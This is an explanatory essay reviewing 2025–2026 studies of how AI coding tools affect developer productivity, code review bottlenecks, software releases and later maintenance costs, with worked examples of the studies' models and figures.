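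Suppose a developer spends her 40-hour week fixing bugs. She could also build dashboards for her colleagues, but each would take ten hours, so she doesn't. Then she gets an AI tool that doesn't speed up bug fixing but cuts the time to build a dashboard to one hour. She now spends 36 hours a week fixing bugs and four hours building four dashboards.

- On her old tasks she has gained nothing, because bugs take as long as before.
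- Her new week would have taken 76 hours without AI, so on her new tasks she is 1.9 times as fast.
- A dashboard must be worth less to her than ten hours of bug fixing, or she would have built some before. It must be worth more than one hour, or she would not build any now. Her new week is therefore worth somewhere between 40 and 76 hours of bug fixing.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the mathematics behind this and uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for cases where the gain on new tasks greatly exceeds the gain in value. The developer's dashboards would be an example if each were worth only slightly more than an hour.

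The follow-up trial probably measured roughly the gain on old tasks, because developers held back tasks they would not have wanted to do by hand. Counts of what developers produce with AI come closer to the gain on new tasks, so they tend to overstate the benefit. Thomas Kwa, in another item in METR's *Notes*, argued that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but much less than eightfold.

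In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about speed, meaning how long tasks take, and value, meaning what they, their team or their managers would find valuable. The median self-reported change in value among the 349 respondents was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt that the change was really so large, and the 2025 trial seems to support that caution.

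Time per task also leaves out what the developer learns. Suppose two developers fix the same payment bug with an agent's help. One merges the agent's change after a glance, and the other spends an extra hour working out how the payment code behaves. Time per task shows only that the second developer was slower. But the developers in METR's 2025 study were hard for AI to speed up partly because they had spent years getting to know their projects. Much of that knowledge must have come from slow work on earlier tasks, which a study of time per task would have counted only as extra time.

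### Two explanations for refusing to work without AI

The refusals that spoiled METR's follow-up are evidence about AI tools, but they have at least two explanations. METR leans towards the view that the tools are very useful, and thinks developers refused mainly because they had come to expect larger gains. Bowley favours the view that developers have become so dependent on AI that they will no longer work without it. One of METR's participants compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The comparison fits either explanation, since a car is faster than walking, and people who always take one may also get out of the habit of walking.

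Both explanations may be true. Developers may also refuse to work without AI because working with it is more pleasant, whether or not it is quicker. In the 2025 trial, some said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor afterwards, even though AI had slowed the group down on average.

Dependence on AI can increase the measured time saving, so a larger saving does not necessarily mean that AI has become more useful. Suppose a task takes a developer four hours by hand and two with AI, a saving of 50%. A year later she is out of practice and needs five hours by hand, but still two with AI. A trial would now measure a saving of 60%, but only because she has become slower without AI.

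To separate the two, a researcher would need to time the same developers without AI on comparable tasks, year after year. The ten developers who returned for METR's second experiment did work without AI in both, but on different tasks that they chose themselves, so a change in their times might only reflect the change in tasks. Developers who have lost a lot of practice also have a strong reason to turn down an experiment that makes them work by hand, so those most likely to have become dependent on AI are among the least likely to appear in the data.

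## From more code to more released software

Time saved on a task benefits a company only if the finished work reaches its users. AI has sped up some of the steps needed to release software much more than others, so a large increase in code can lead to only a small increase in released software.

### The gain at each stage

Demirer and colleagues measured the gain at six stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers. Microsoft supplied records of who used Copilot. The researchers identified users of other tools from traces in public projects, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads at the start of a conversation. They compared the change in each adopter's output with the change for a matched developer from a year earlier.

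The preferred estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because developers experiment heavily with a new tool at first. Commits rose by 259% in the first week after developers began using an agent, but the gain later settled at 109%. The last column of the table compares a developer who uses all three generations of tools with one who uses none.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three combined |
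|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | 1.3 times |

Developers who used synchronous agents, which work alongside them, wrote more than eight times as many lines of code as before and opened 65% more pull requests, but published only 20% more releases. Asynchronous agents increased pull requests more than commits, probably because they open pull requests themselves.

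The combined figures are sums of three separate estimates from different groups of developers, so Demirer and colleagues did not observe any one group writing 17.3 times as much code. The sum for releases leaves out asynchronous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves. If these agents help developers release more often, the figure of 1.3 is too low.

The steep drop from lines to files probably overstates the loss, because agents tend to write wordier code than people do and some of the extra lines may never have had any value. But wordiness does not explain the decline from commits to releases, which matters more to a company.

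The estimates also average each developer's percentage change, so an occasional contributor counts as much as a full-time one. If one developer goes from two commits a week to four and another from 50 to 55, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 13% more commits. With synchronous agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. A company's full-time engineers are probably more like the most active group.

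Demirer and colleagues used two products without AI to check how much of the gain a busy spell could explain. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid GitHub account, did not increase their commits in the long run, while developers who began using Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits. A busy spell could therefore account for part of the 109% gain from synchronous agents, but not most of it.

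The release figures are the least certain. Most developers had published no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption, so this part of the analysis excludes them. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code and hardly at all among users of Codex or Copilot's synchronous agent, with wide margins of error. The pooled gain also built up gradually, as one would expect if code takes months to reach a release, so 30 weeks may capture only part of it. A team that publishes on a fixed monthly schedule will also show no gain in releases, even if each version contains twice as many new features.

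### Why the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with new effort. In one stage, such as turning code into merged pull requests, output is

Y = [aA^r + (1 − a)H^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Here A is the AI-assisted output from the previous stage, such as code waiting for review, and H is human effort, such as hours of careful reading. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the stage relies on A. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When s is above 1, enough code can make up for a shortage of reviewers. When s is below 1, the inputs are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, and a factory with plenty of frames needs more wheels to make more bicycles.

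Demirer and colleagues estimate that s is 0.25, which makes r equal to −3 and the inputs strong complements. Suppose that a is 0.5 and that A and H both start at 1, so Y also starts at 1.

- If AI doubles A, then A^r is 2^(−3), or 0.125. The bracket comes to 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21. Output rises by about 21%.
- If AI multiplies A by ten, A^r is 0.001 and the bracket is 0.5005. Output rises by about 26%.
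- If A grows without limit, A^r shrinks to zero and the bracket to 0.5. Output still rises by only 26%, which is the ceiling.

Under this formula, once a team has ten times as much code, more code adds almost nothing to Y. But doubling H at that point, by adding reviewers or making each one twice as effective, raises Y from 1.26 to 2.51.

The ceiling depends heavily on s. With a still at 0.5, the ceiling is 100% if s is 0.5 and 700% if s is 0.75, and there is no ceiling once s reaches 1. Demirer and colleagues estimated s from the autocomplete results because autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so any gain at a later stage must have carried over from the writing of lines. Their best fit also puts the weight on A at 0.75 instead of 0.5, which raises the ceiling for a single stage to 59%.

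However, five stages separate a line of code from a release, and the gain shrinks at each one. With the fitted values, even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9%, close to the 10% that Demirer and colleagues measured for autocomplete. Synchronous agents raised releases by 20%, which is above the model's limit for a tool that only writes code. This is probably because agents also help at later stages, for example by grouping changes or summarising them for a reviewer.

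The model is deliberately simple and holds human effort fixed at the later stages, but a developer who writes code faster can spend some of the saved time on reviewing. Demirer and colleagues also fitted its two parameters to five data points, all from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022. The general result, that extra code brings smaller and smaller gains while human effort stays the same, is more trustworthy than any particular estimate of the ceiling.

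### More apps but no more use

A release counts as output even if nobody downloads it. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four places where developers publish software: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Monthly releases on Google Play fell from over 120,000 in 2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, then rose to about 60,000. SourceForge showed no acceleration.

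Use of new apps did not grow with the number released. For each month's new apps, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads received in their first three months. These totals stayed roughly flat on the two phone stores and continued to fall on Chrome. The share of new apps that hardly anyone used went up. On Apple's store, the proportion with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Among Chrome extensions, the proportion with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

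Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations but cannot choose between them. AI may have made publishing so much easier that people now release apps that were not worth publishing before. Or the new apps may be as good as the old ones but compete for the fixed amount of time people have to spend on their phones. The distinction matters for company policy because better testing and design could fix the first problem but not the second.

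The extra apps may be useful even though use is flat. An app that a club secretary writes for eight members may serve them well and still fall below the threshold. The data also don't cover software that companies write for their own staff or sell to other businesses, which is what many professional engineers work on.

### Finished projects inside companies

Chen and Stratton studied software development at companies using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The records cover 718 firms and about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. They include code from systems such as GitHub, tasks from the issue tracker Jira, and meetings from calendars.

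Chen and Stratton's comparison depends on why firms adopted AI tools at different times. Firms differ in how long they take to test a tool and complete security and legal reviews, and Chen and Stratton argue that these delays have little to do with how fast a firm was going to grow. If they are right, the difference in timing works somewhat like random assignment.

AI assistants that suggest code had small effects, with 12% more lines, 9% more commits and 5% more pull requests. Only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents had larger and clearer effects, with 30% more lines, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, mainly because they were measured across whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the tools.

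Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues, which teams close once the code is in service, and resolved epics, which are whole projects or features. Both rose slightly, but the increases could be due to chance. For agents, the estimates rule out a gain in finished work of more than 12%, so the gain in finished work was at most about half the 23% gain in pull requests, and perhaps zero.

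If teams took on bigger issues after adopting AI tools, the same number of closed issues would represent more work. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue, and found that the average prediction did not change after adoption. This suggests that the issues did not get bigger, but the predictions would not reflect improvements that the issue tracker does not record, such as fewer bugs in a feature.

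In the same data, reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If reviewers had had time to spare, the extra pull requests would simply have gone through. Chen and Stratton conclude that review limits how much of the agents' gain reaches finished work.

In its own commentary on the January version of the study, Jellyfish suggested other reasons. Engineers may spend the time they save on testing or cleaning up old code, and firms may use AI for minor bugs rather than important features. Jellyfish has an interest in showing that AI tools can be worthwhile, but both reasons are plausible, and both could apply even if review is also a bottleneck.

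Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but the estimate for engineering staff alone was less precise and is compatible with a fall of up to 13.8%. Employment matters for productivity because a firm can also benefit from AI by producing the same software with fewer people. The firms in this study had not clearly done so by March 2026.

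### Delivery speed and stability

DORA studies the same question through surveys. According to TechTarget's *Google DORA*, its 2024 survey linked AI use with slower delivery, but its 2025 survey did not. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports the results of the later survey, which ran in June and July 2025. According to its main estimates, quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk, if two people have the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will tend to report higher throughput and better product performance, but also more instability. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, writes that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability in teams without solid foundations.

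Higher throughput can be worth some instability. A hypothetical team deploys 20 times a month with a 10% failure rate, so 18 deployments succeed and two fail. With AI, it deploys 30 times with a 15% failure rate, so about 25 succeed and four or five fail. Customers get more improvements but more than twice as many breakdowns, which may be acceptable for a photo-sharing app but not for a bank's payment system.

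DORA's newest report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (April 2026), is a guide to calculating the return on investment (ROI) in AI. It uses the 2025 research instead of a new survey. DORA describes AI as an amplifier because it helps teams that already test and deploy well and worsens the problems of those that do not. In the report's example, a developer writes code much faster with an assistant, but the code piles up at manual security reviews or fragile deployment systems.

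DORA expects most organisations to follow a J-curve, in which productivity dips after they adopt AI and later rises above where it began. It attributes the dip to three causes: developers have to learn the tools, they have to check generated code (the "verification tax"), and the company has to expand its testing and approval systems to handle more changes. All three are real, but the J-curve is hard to disprove because, as DORA says, nobody can predict how deep the dip will be or how long it will last. A company two years into a slump could not tell from the curve whether to wait or to cancel its subscriptions. DORA also advises treating its own calculations as a "high-uncertainty estimate" (quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

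DORA's survey found faster delivery, while Chen and Stratton found no clear increase in finished work in company Jira records. Part of this apparent disagreement comes from the measures, since a team that splits its work into smaller changes will deploy more often without completing more projects. DORA's respondents also judged their own teams, and people who are keen on AI may view both AI and their team's delivery more favorably. The Jira records are better evidence of finished work.

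### Whether better models will clear the queue

A common reply is that review is a temporary bottleneck, because AI will soon check code well enough that nobody has to wait for a human. In the production model, a stage no longer limits output once AI can do it without human effort. Demirer and colleagues note that each generation of tools has handled later stages of software production than the last, and they expect the gap between code and releases to narrow. They also found that the gains of Claude Code's earliest users rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025.

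Data from public GitHub projects seem to support the reply. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from all five agents studied merged faster on average than those from people. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) has the same result for every month it covers. But better reviewing may not be the reason. Agents may get smaller, more self-contained jobs, and projects merge a larger share of agents' pull requests than of people's with no recorded review, although that share has been falling. Four of the five agents also drew more comments per pull request than human authors did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) discusses a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, who found that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

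Averages mix two kinds of pull request. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that 28.3% of 33,707 pull requests opened by agents merged instantly. Others took up a great deal of reviewers' time, and agents often abandoned the work when the feedback was a matter of judgement. As a partial remedy that doesn't require a better coding model, the paper presents a program that uses simple clues, such as file types and the size of the change, to predict which pull requests will take the most time to review. A team that examined only the 20% the program ranked highest would catch 69% of these time-consuming pull requests.

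In a newer study, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 others at one company in July and August 2026. They do not name the company, but three of the four researchers work for Microsoft and the fourth was an intern there. Of the survey respondents, 82% had used AI review themselves. If AI review were reducing the backlog of code awaiting review, the people who used it should have had less trouble keeping up.

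None of the four measures of exposure to AI review was associated with less difficulty keeping up with reviews. Respondents who had used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not (correlation 0.16). Among all respondents, 56% said keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier.

Developers with the longest queues have the most reason to try AI review, which could produce this correlation even if the tools saved them time. Among respondents, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% that it had made them faster. Their opinion of their own speed is weak evidence, given how badly the developers in METR's 2025 trial judged theirs. Still, AI could be saving time on each review while the number and size of reviews grow enough to outweigh the savings. In the survey, 60% said that overly large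 pull requests had become more common and only 13% that they had become rarer.

Telemetry from software vendors gives similar results. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) includes 2025 figures from Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests and spent 91% more time reviewing them. These increases are similar, so the extra review time may reflect volume more than difficulty. The same teams completed only 21% more tasks.

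A review queue can also shrink because reviewers read less carefully. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 47% said their reviews were now more often less thorough than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Approving changes at a glance shortens review times and increases the amount of merged code, just as better tools would, so time in review cannot distinguish the two. The problems caused by a careless approval may appear only when someone later has to change the code.

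Organisations also disagree about whether people should review code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the security company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Guidelines from Debian, which maintains a version of the Linux operating system, and from OWASP, a foundation for software security, require human review of every pull request. Review will remain a bottleneck for organisations that follow such a rule, however good the models become, because they want a person to be responsible for each change. They can still reduce the time each review takes. Respondents to the survey thought the most useful steps were for companies to give people time and support for reviewing, and for authors of code to check their own work before review, for example with an AI review.

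Some bottlenecks have eased quickly. In early 2026, oversized AI-generated changes were breaking builds, the automatic runs that compile and test software. By August, success rates on main branches had recovered from a five-year low, according to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a newsletter drawing on more than 22 million runs and published by CircleCI, which sells a service for running them. Yet most teams were not delivering any faster, which the newsletter attributes to the growing number of unfinished projects that each developer has to attend to. Activity on feature branches, where developers keep work they have not yet merged, had risen by 40% since the first quarter.

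When teams do merge much more code, the strain can extend beyond code review to running the live product. Spotify's merged changes per month more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company then had to change how it tests software, watches for faults and reverses bad updates.

Better models will therefore probably make human review a smaller constraint, at least for routine changes, but the evidence up to late 2026 does not show that this has happened yet. Even then, not all of the gain in code would reach users. In an interview with Eastwood for *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer said that AI can clear a bottleneck as long as the process does not depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Choosing which feature to build next, or judging whether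 a change suits a system that has grown over 15 years, depends on such knowledge. Companies that want more from faster coding may have to put more people on those decisions and fewer on writing code.

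## The later cost of changing the code

Software continues to cost money after its release because people have to fix it, adapt it to new requirements and keep it working as the systems around it change. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an analysis by the software engineer Barry Boehm in which maintenance made up around 70% of the total cost of software. At that share, an AI tool that made new code 30% cheaper to write and 30% more expensive to maintain would raise the total cost by 12%.

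### How researchers measure maintainability

Nobody can observe maintainability on the day a team merges a change, so researchers use several stand-ins.

| Measure | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis warnings | Run a program that reads the code without executing it and flags suspicious patterns, such as unused variables or unsafe database queries | Some warnings are false alarms, and a bigger codebase collects more of them |
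| Complexity | Count the branches and loops, sometimes with extra weight for nesting one inside another | Some problems need complicated code |
| Duplication | Calculate the share of lines that sit in repeated blocks | Misses code that does the same job in different words |
| Rework | Count revisions before a change is merged, or edits to it afterwards | People edit code both because it is faulty and because it is useful |
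| Time to change | Ask somebody who did not write the code to change it, and time them | Expensive, so it covers few tasks |

The oldest complexity measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent routes through a piece of code. A function with no decisions scores 1, and each decision adds 1. If the online shop's delivery function makes separate decisions based on country, weight and membership, it scores at least 4. A developer who changes it has to think about each route.

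Rework after a merge is the hardest of these measures to interpret. Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects, and analysed them in 88 ways that earlier researchers might reasonably have chosen. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, usually went unchanged for at least as long as human-written code. The result for Devin, an agent that works alone, depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed people changing Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for the fact that one commit often changes many lines of the same project, only three did, which is no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

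A clear difference in how often code is modified can have several explanations. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) reports that developers modify AI-generated files less often than human-written ones, and notes that the files may be stable, little used or hard to understand. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which covers 37,623 pull requests and follows the merged ones for 90 days, finds larger differences between agents than between agents and people on several measures.

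### A new developer takes over the code

The time a new person needs to change the code is closest to what a company wants to know. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application and submitted 76 working solutions, 39 written with AI and 37 without. The AI users took a median of 30.7% less time. The researchers did not randomise this comparison because they let people who preferred AI use it, which reduced the risk of cheating. The AI group contained more Java beginners and fewer advanced Java developers than the other group.

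In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Those who inherited code written with AI took a median of 136 minutes, and those who inherited code written without it took 173. But times varied so much that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time (p = 0.56). Borg and colleagues also found no significant difference in test coverage or in CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains patterns known to make code hard to read. CodeScene, where Borg works, sells the tool that calculates the score.

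A large penalty for inheriting AI-assisted code is therefore unlikely in this setting, but a moderate one is possible. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but got 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. For code from habitual AI users, their model's estimates range from the next developer taking 46% less time to taking 33% more. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are the participants' own estimates.

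The researchers collected their data between October 2024 and January 2025, before coding agents were widely used. Most of the AI users worked with Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and none of them gave the whole task to an agent. Participants also passed on only code that met a set of acceptance tests, so the second group never received a plainly broken feature.

The solutions did differ in size. Four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody in the other group added more than 660. One AI user added 10,788 lines, roughly 90% of them comments, tests and a styling library, and earned the second-highest CodeHealth score of the phase. CodeHealth is an average over all files, so a developer can raise it by adding a lot of tidy code, even though the next person has more to read.

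### Two months of extra speed

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed whole projects, because one handover cannot show what happens when a team uses AI for everything it writes. They found 806 open-source projects on GitHub whose developers had added a configuration file for Cursor, and treated the date of the first such file as the date of adoption. Most adopted between August 2024 and March 2025, while Cursor was changing from a chat tool that could edit several files into an agent. They matched these projects with 1,380 others that had similar recent activity and the same main programming language but no Cursor files, then compared changes in the two groups using difference-in-differences on monthly data up to August 2025.

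Commits rose by 55% in the first month after adoption of Cursor and by 15% in the second. Lines added rose to several times their usual level in the first month. After two months, neither commits nor lines added were clearly above what He and colleagues would have expected without Cursor. Warnings and complexity also rose, and stayed up.

| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Distinguishable from chance? |
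|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

Much of the increase in warnings and complexity came from the projects getting bigger. When He and colleagues held a project's size and pace constant, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. A team that had expanded its code as fast by hand would probably have had about as many warnings. Cursor seems mainly to have helped these teams produce more code of roughly ordinary quality, though slightly more complex.

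The figures for quality are less certain than those for speed. He and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other standard methods, and all three showed the early burst of lines added. One of the alternatives gave smaller but still significant increases in warnings (18%) and complexity (26%). The other showed no significant change in either, perhaps because it analyses each month's adopters separately and many of these groups had fewer than 100 projects. He and colleagues therefore advise caution about the quality results. However, warnings and complexity rose more in projects where Cursor users wrote most of the code, as one would expect if Cursor caused the increases.

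### From complexity back to speed

He and colleagues tested whether complicated code slows down later work. Their second model estimates how the complexity of a project's code in one month affects the number of lines added the next month, using data from earlier months to separate cause from effect. The coefficient is −0.718, with both quantities on a logarithmic scale, so a 1% rise in complexity reduces the next month's added lines by about 0.7%. For larger changes, the number of added lines is multiplied by the ratio of new to old complexity raised to the power −0.718.

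- Complexity rose by 41.6%, a ratio of 1.416. Since 1.416^(−0.718) is 0.78, lines added fall by about 22%.
- Warnings rose by 30.3% and have a coefficient of −0.588. Since 1.303^(−0.588) is 0.86, lines added fall by about 14%.

A 22% loss would matter to a company, but it is too small to explain why the gain disappeared. In the same model, adopting Cursor multiplies lines added by about 2.8. Complexity would have to reach 4.3 times its old level to cancel that increase, but it only reached 1.4 times.

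He et al. therefore suggest that many developers also stopped using Cursor, after trying it on the jobs it does best, such as quick prototypes, and then getting frustrated with jobs it does badly. The data offer some support, because projects still had higher output in months when somebody edited the Cursor configuration. However, developers may also be more likely to edit it in busy months, so this evidence is not conclusive. If abandonment is the main reason for the two-month limit, the limit reflects Cursor as it was in early 2025 more than the effect of maintenance, and a tool that developers kept using could have a longer effect on both speed and complexity.

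He and colleagues write in the published paper that doubling complexity cuts lines added by 64.5% and doubling warnings cuts them by 50.3%. These percentages need correcting, because the coefficients in the paper's table imply about 39% and 33%. The paper's estimate of how far complexity would have to rise to cancel the gain does match the table, so the incorrect percentages may be left over from an earlier version.

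### Flaws that stay in the code

He et al. could not tell which lines of a project's code AI had written. Liu, Widyasari et al. (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked only at commits with an explicit sign of AI authorship, such as an agent's account name or a line crediting Claude as co-author. They collected 302,600 such commits by five assistants in 6,299 GitHub projects and ran static analysis on the code just before and after each one to see which problems the commit had added or removed.

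AI-written commits had introduced 484,366 problems:

- 89.3% were code smells, which do not break the program but make it harder to understand or change;
- 6.0% were correctness issues, such as using a variable that nobody had defined;
- 4.7% were security issues, including risky patterns that an attacker could not necessarily exploit yet.

About 9% of the commits introduced any problems, and those that did introduced 17 or 18 each on average. Many of the problems were minor. The most common was an error handler so broad that it could hide the cause of a failure. Others were more serious. In an Intel project for depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. The line stayed in the code for more than three weeks before a maintainer fixed it.

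Liu and colleagues then found that 22.7% of the problems were still in the latest version of the project. The share was similar for problems less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%). Developers may fix most flaws quickly or never, although the older and newer groups also came from different mixes of tools. By February 2026, more than 100,000 of these problems had accumulated, but about half of the commits were less than three months old, so the total mostly reflects how quickly AI-written code was spreading.

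The survival rate is hard to judge without knowing how many human-made flaws survive, and Liu and colleagues did not make that comparison. They argue that a reliable sample of purely human commits is hard to assemble because many developers now use AI without leaving a trace. In a sample they checked by hand, about 14% of the flagged problems were false alarms.

AI-written commits also removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced, although some of the removed smells may have disappeared only because a commit deleted the code. But the commits introduced more correctness problems than they fixed, and about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. This fits the idea that AI tools are good at routine tidying and worse at changes that depend on how the rest of the program behaves.

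### Who does the upkeep

Maintenance work may fall on different people from those who save time with AI tools. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's open-source projects after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. The preview officially supported only some programming languages, so the study compares projects and contributors in those languages with those in others.

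Output rose in the supported languages, mainly because of occasional contributors. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests. Core contributors, the experienced people who keep a project running, made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more code. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more revision before they were merged, which Xu and colleagues treat as a sign of technical debt.

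The study's title claims more than its results show. Core contributors wrote less code, but reviewing is productive work too, and a project may benefit when its experts spend more time on newcomers' contributions. The 2.4% rise in revisions is small, and newcomers' code might need more correction with or without AI. Xu and colleagues could not see who used Copilot, and the tool was an early autocomplete. Their data are stronger evidence that core contributors shifted from writing code to reviewing it. A company that measured only the whole project's output would have recorded a gain and missed that the few people able to maintain it were writing less code of their own.

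Newer data on agents suggest the same. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* found that people did about 83% of the maintenance on AI-generated files. Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the later changes to agents' code, however they counted the changes.

### Why the results differ

The four main studies seem to disagree about whether AI makes code harder to maintain, but they observed very different things.

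| Study | Tool | What the researchers observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Early Copilot | Microsoft's open-source projects after June 2021 | Slightly more rework, and more of the reviewing done by core contributors |
| Borg and colleagues | Mostly Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor | One small feature, then one later change by a new person | No detectable difference |
| He and colleagues | Cursor, as it became an agent | Whole projects over many months | Lasting rise in warnings and complexity |
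| Liu and colleagues | Five assistants, including agents | Individual AI-written commits and what became of their flaws | 22.7% of flaws remained, with no human comparison |

The amount of code is probably the most important difference. Everyone in the experiment by Borg and colleagues built the same feature, so AI could speed up the work but not increase the number of features. The Cursor projects could grow as much as their developers liked. Suppose one engineer can maintain 50,000 lines of the online shop's code, and the shop has 100,000 lines and two engineers. With AI, the team adds 40,000 lines that are equally easy to maintain. A test like the one by Borg and colleagues would find no difference in how easy the code is to maintain, yet the shop's code now needs 2.8 engineers. Whether the extra upkeep is worthwhile depends on how much the new features earn.

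A new developer can usually work around one awkward function, but the trouble grows when the next ten changes all go into it. An experiment with a single later change can't measure this growth. The field studies can, but they leave more doubt about the cause.

The tools differ too. Developers can check a few suggested lines more closely than a change an agent makes to a dozen files at once. The experiment by Borg and colleagues is good evidence that carefully finished, working code does not become hard to maintain merely because AI helped to write it, but it is weak evidence about a codebase that agents have been extending for a year.

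### Whether agents can do the upkeep

Supporters of coding agents reply that agents will soon maintain the code themselves. If they can, it matters less whether people find the code easy to change. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested this ability by having agents work on code that agents had written earlier.

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 agents 36 problems, each split into three to eight steps. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. It then extends the tool to support JavaScript and C++, then to search for patterns in the structure of the code, then to correct what it finds, and finally to handle Go, Rust and Java. An agent that designs the first version only for Python has to rewrite it later. At each step the agent sees the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the tests or its earlier conversation.

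No agent completed all the steps of any problem. The best agent, which used GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps. This is a strict measure because each step includes the tests from all earlier steps, so one early mistake can cause every later step to fail. The same agent passed 66.8% when only the core tests for the current step counted. The average cost per step more than doubled between the first step and the last.

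Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code changed, using structural erosion, which they define as the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. To calculate this share, they multiply each function's complexity by the square root of its length in lines. Suppose the shop's program has one function with complexity 15 and 100 lines, which counts for 15 × 10 = 150, and five simple functions that count for 30 each. Erosion is 150 out of 300, or 50%. An agent now has to add a discount rule.

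- If it puts the rule into the big function, which grows to complexity 18 and 121 lines, that function counts for 18 × 11 = 198. Erosion rises to 57%.
- If it writes a separate function with complexity 3 and 25 lines, the new function counts for 3 × 5 = 15. Erosion falls to 48%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, rose in 75.5%. The agents' code was twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source Python projects, and it got worse more quickly. Telling the agents to write clean code gave them a better start but did not slow the decline.

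Newer models did not always write cleaner code, as the results for two families show:

| Model | Steps passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 75% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 76% | 48% |

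OpenAI's models improved considerably over these versions, while Anthropic's produced slightly more eroded and verbose code. The decline is therefore not inevitable with coding agents, but a company can't assume that the next model will fix it.

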